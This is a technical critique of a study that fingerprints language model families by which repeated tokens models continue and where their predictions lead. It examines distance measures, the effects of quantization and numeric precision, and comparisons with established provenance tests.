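Models number their tokens differently, so Vera Zúñiga compared tokens by their strings. Before loading any model, he fixed a list of 4,090 candidates, mostly the 2,000 most frequent words in a sample of The Pile, each with and without a leading space. Twelve models trained on The Pile all have single tokens for 3,471 of these strings. For each of these 3,471 strings t, he gave every model the pair (t, t) and recorded whether it predicted t again, which for RoPE models is equivalent to Liu's one-token test. The result varied between models for 1,684 of the strings, so the sets of strings that models repeat could differ in many ways.

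He measured the distance between two models as the number of strings that continue themselves in one model but not in the other (the Hamming distance). He then guessed each model's family from its nearest neighbor among the other eleven, and was right for 7 of the 12 models.

Picking a neighbor at random would give the right family 22.7% of the time. That rate is consistent with families of five, three, two and two models, with Pythia the largest. If those are the sizes, always answering "Pythia" would get 5 of the 12 models right, so getting 7 right is not impressive.

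The weakness is in the distance itself. If A and B are the two sets and |A| is the number of tokens in A, then

distance = |A| + |B| − 2|A ∩ B|

where A ∩ B contains the tokens that are in both. The distance can never be smaller than the difference between the two sizes, or larger than their sum. Two small sets are therefore always close, even if they have no token in common.

This happened to RWKV-4 169M, which has 74 self-continuing tokens. The table compares it with Pythia 1B, an unrelated transformer, and with a larger RWKV-4 model. The set sizes follow from the distances and overlap figures that Vera Zúñiga reports.

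| | Pythia 1B | RWKV-4 430M |
|---|---|---|
| Self-continuing tokens | 13 | 446 |
| Shared with RWKV-4 169M | 9 | 54 |
| Distance from RWKV-4 169M | 74 + 13 − 18 = 69 | 74 + 446 − 108 = 412 |
| Distance if they shared every possible token | 61 | 372 |
| Distance if they shared none | 87 | 520 |

Pythia 1B would be nearer to RWKV-4 169M than the sibling would, even if Pythia 1B shared no tokens with it and the sibling shared all 74. Across all 66 pairs of models, the distance correlates with the sum of the two set sizes at 0.9128, so size alone explains about 83% of the variation in distance.

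The problem would be worse for fine-tuned models, which a fingerprint most needs to identify. Liu found 802 fixed-point tokens in the base version of Qwen 3 8B and 20 in the instruct version, so the distance between them is at least 782. The instruct version of Qwen 3 14B has 8, so its distance from the 8B instruct model is at most 28.

A distance that corrects for set size might do better, but this example isn't encouraging. The overlap between RWKV-4 169M and Pythia 1B is 69% of the smaller set, compared with 73% for RWKV-4 169M and its sibling. As a share of all the tokens in either set, the overlap is about 12% in both cases. Vera Zúñiga doesn't report how many families a corrected distance would identify, so his result is stronger evidence against the Hamming distance than against using the sets.

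### Where the other tokens lead

The sweep also shows which token a model predicts when it does not repeat t. Vera Zúñiga calls this token the destination of t. To compare two models, he takes the strings that neither model repeats and calculates the fraction that have the same destination in both. Suppose both models predict a comma after two copies of "green" and a line break after two copies of "7", but they predict different words after two copies of "of". They agree on two of the three strings.

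This removes almost all of the effect of set size, and the correlation falls from 0.9128 to −0.0932. The table shows both measures for Pythia 410M.

| Pythia 410M compared with | Distance between sets | Agreement on destinations |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights in another number format | 0 | 71.3% |
| The deduplicated version | 2 | 63.6% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 276 | 39.0% |
| Mamba 370M | 661 | 34.9% |
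| RWKV-4 430M | 440 | 33.9% |

Even models from different families agree on more than a third of the strings. Some of this could be because every model often predicts common tokens such as the comma. Vera Zúñiga calculated how much agreement to expect from two versions of this explanation, using Pythia 410M and its deduplicated version:

- If he redraws each destination at random from tokens of similar frequency, the two models agree on 14.3% of strings.
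- If each model keeps its favorite destinations but pairs them with the input strings independently, they agree on 8.0%. For example, two models that each send 20% of their tokens to the comma would both choose it for 4% of strings.

The actual agreement of 63.6% is far above both, so the two models must respond similarly to particular strings. But they are the two most closely related models in the table, which makes them an easy test. Fixed points can identify a family only if its members agree with each other more than with outsiders, and neither calculation tests this.

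In the nearest-neighbor test, the destinations identified 10 of the 12 families correctly. Both errors were Mamba models whose nearest neighbor was an RWKV model, the other recurrent family. The destinations might therefore reflect the type of architecture rather than the family. They might also reflect the tokenizer, since 11 of the 12 models used one of two vocabularies.

To separate these explanations, Vera Zúñiga added seven transformers, one each from Llama, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, Falcon, StableLM and SmolLM, which left 3,355 shared strings. A model with no relatives in the pool has no correct neighbor, so he scored only the original twelve models, looking for their neighbors among all nineteen. The success rate was again 0.8333, compared with 0.1389 by chance.

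That is clearly better than chance or always answering "Pythia". But the result is based on only four families, and the method apparently failed on both members of one of them. Adding distractors made the test harder but didn't show that the method works on any new family.

The tokenizer remains a partial confound, because models in a family usually share one. Sharing a family raised average agreement by 20.3 percentage points and sharing a tokenizer raised it by 12, but these effects overlap. Pythia 410M agrees slightly more with GPT-Neo 125M, which uses a different tokenizer, than with Mamba 370M, which uses the same one. This counts against the tokenizer as the main cause and may favor the family explanation.

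Some evidence also suggests that architecture has an effect, since every model's nearest neighbor was of its own type, recurrent or transformer. When Vera Zúñiga left out each model's most common destination, the balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the two types, dropped from 1.0 to 0.90. He compares this with 0.7895, the share of transformers in the pool. This baseline is too strict, because always answering "transformer" would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. The larger concern is that the pool has just four recurrent models, and the idea came from those same four. A model that combines Mamba layers with attention would have been a good test, but it failed to load.

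Adding more varied models reduces the number of strings on which they can all be compared. When he added a model with a vocabulary of 30,000 mostly non-Latin tokens, the number of strings that all the models store as single tokens fell from 3,471 to 152. Comparing each pair of models on the strings that those two share would avoid this, but he hasn't tried it.

### Compressed models and rounding

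People often run compressed versions of a model, so a useful fingerprint has to survive compression. A common method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Vera Zúñiga rounded the weights in every linear layer and left the embeddings unchanged.

| Change | Agreement on destinations |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 90.0% |
| Training on deduplicated data instead | 63.5% |
| Rounding to 4 bits, in groups of 128 weights | 18.1% |
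| Rounding to 4 bits, one scale per output channel | 1.0% |

The coarser steps explain the difference between 8 and 4 bits. If the largest weight in a channel is 0.7, the possible values are about 0.0055 apart at 8 bits and 0.1 apart at 4 bits. At 4 bits, every weight smaller than 0.05 becomes zero. Grouping helps because each group of 128 weights has its own scale, so one large weight affects only its own group.

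The 1% agreement is lower than the 8% expected by chance between Pythia 410M and its deduplicated version. The rounded model's most frequent outputs are probably entirely different from the unrounded model's.

The fixed-point set also fails, but the Hamming distance doesn't make this clear. At 4 bits, Pythia 410M loses all 8 of the self-continuing tokens it had among the 3,471 strings. Its answers on the other strings don't change, so the Hamming distance still gives 99.8% agreement. The share of fixed points that survive, which is zero here, is the better measure.

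These tests may understate how well 4-bit models do in practice. Vera Zúñiga did not test calibration, a step in common methods that uses sample text to choose how to round. *GPTQ* (2022) reports that 4-bit rounding with calibration raised the perplexity of a 175-billion-parameter model by 0.03, compared with 2.2 for plain rounding. *AWQ* (2023) found that plain rounding worked quite well with groups of 128 weights, and that calibration improved on it. But both methods aim to preserve predictions on ordinary text, so they may not preserve them on unusual text, such as a token followed by itself.

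Even without compression, switching between bfloat16 and float32 can change many destinations. Across eight models, agreement between the two formats ranged from 0.201 for Pythia 70M to 0.9778. Vera Zúñiga calls this the precision floor, because a difference between two models means little if it is no larger than the difference between running one model in each format. Within Pythia, agreement rose steadily with size, to 0.8989 for the 1B model. But small models can also have high agreement, as GPT-Neo 125M did at 0.9569.

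Comparing a bfloat16 copy with a float32 reference can't identify Pythia 70M, because the two versions agree with each other less than Pythia 410M agrees with unrelated models, although the figures come from somewhat different sets of strings.

Keeping only the predictions with a clear margin doesn't solve the problem. At the threshold Vera Zúñiga had chosen in advance, Pythia 410M agreed with its deduplicated version on 99.81% of the remaining strings and with itself in the other format on 99.83%. The threshold removed the rounding noise but also the differences between the models, apparently because a different training run, like rounding, mostly changes predictions that were nearly tied.

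Numerical format also affects a model's output on ordinary prompts. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model gave matching outputs in two 16-bit formats for only about 41% of prompts, although its outputs within each format were identical every time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) reports that the answer to a request can also depend on which other requests share its batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that float32 results were almost perfectly reproducible across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, while bfloat16 results were much less reproducible. An outsider testing an online service usually can't choose the format or the batch.

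### An established test with ordinary prompts

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) already compared models by how often they predict the same next token. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, they used this to test whether a suspect model derives from a candidate parent. They gave both models thousands of short random prompts and calculated how often the next tokens matched. They then compared the suspect with unrelated control models in the same way, and concluded that it derived from the candidate parent only if it matched the parent significantly more often than it matched any control.

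On two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, this test had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90% with 3,000 prompts per model. Vera Zúñiga used about as many shared strings, but on far fewer models. One test is meant to identify a model's parent and the other its family, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the evidence for the established test is much stronger, and nothing so far suggests that repeated tokens identify models better than ordinary prompts do.

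The established test also becomes less reliable when prompt formats differ between models, and this weakness probably affects repeated tokens even more. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) retested the method on 770 pairs of models, measuring the chance that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one (guessing gives 0.5). This chance was 0.988 when both models received raw prompts. It fell to 0.556 when each model received its recommended format, so that some prompts were raw and others had a chat template around them.

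A chat service normally adds such a template, so an outsider can't send it a bare pair of tokens. Vera Zúñiga showed earlier that putting nine tokens in front of a pair can completely change where a model's trajectories end. Nobody has tested whether the destinations still identify model families when a template comes before the pair.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) avoids the problem by asking models ordinary chat questions, such as to pick a random number between 1 and 100, and comparing how often each answer appears. The same nearest-neighbor approach assigned 59.5% of 163 models to the right family, against 18.4% by chance. This rate is lower than Vera Zúñiga's, but the test was harder because it included many more families and models running on commercial services.

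Bruckner also tests whether a service is running one particular model, with an error rate of 7.3% when false alarms and misses are equally common. Vera Zúñiga makes no claim about individual checkpoints, the saved versions of a model. Repeating his measurement on one checkpoint under the same conditions gives exactly the same result, so repetition can't show how much variation to allow before calling two checkpoints different. He would need to measure the same checkpoint on different hardware and software, then compare the variation in its results with the differences between closely related checkpoints.
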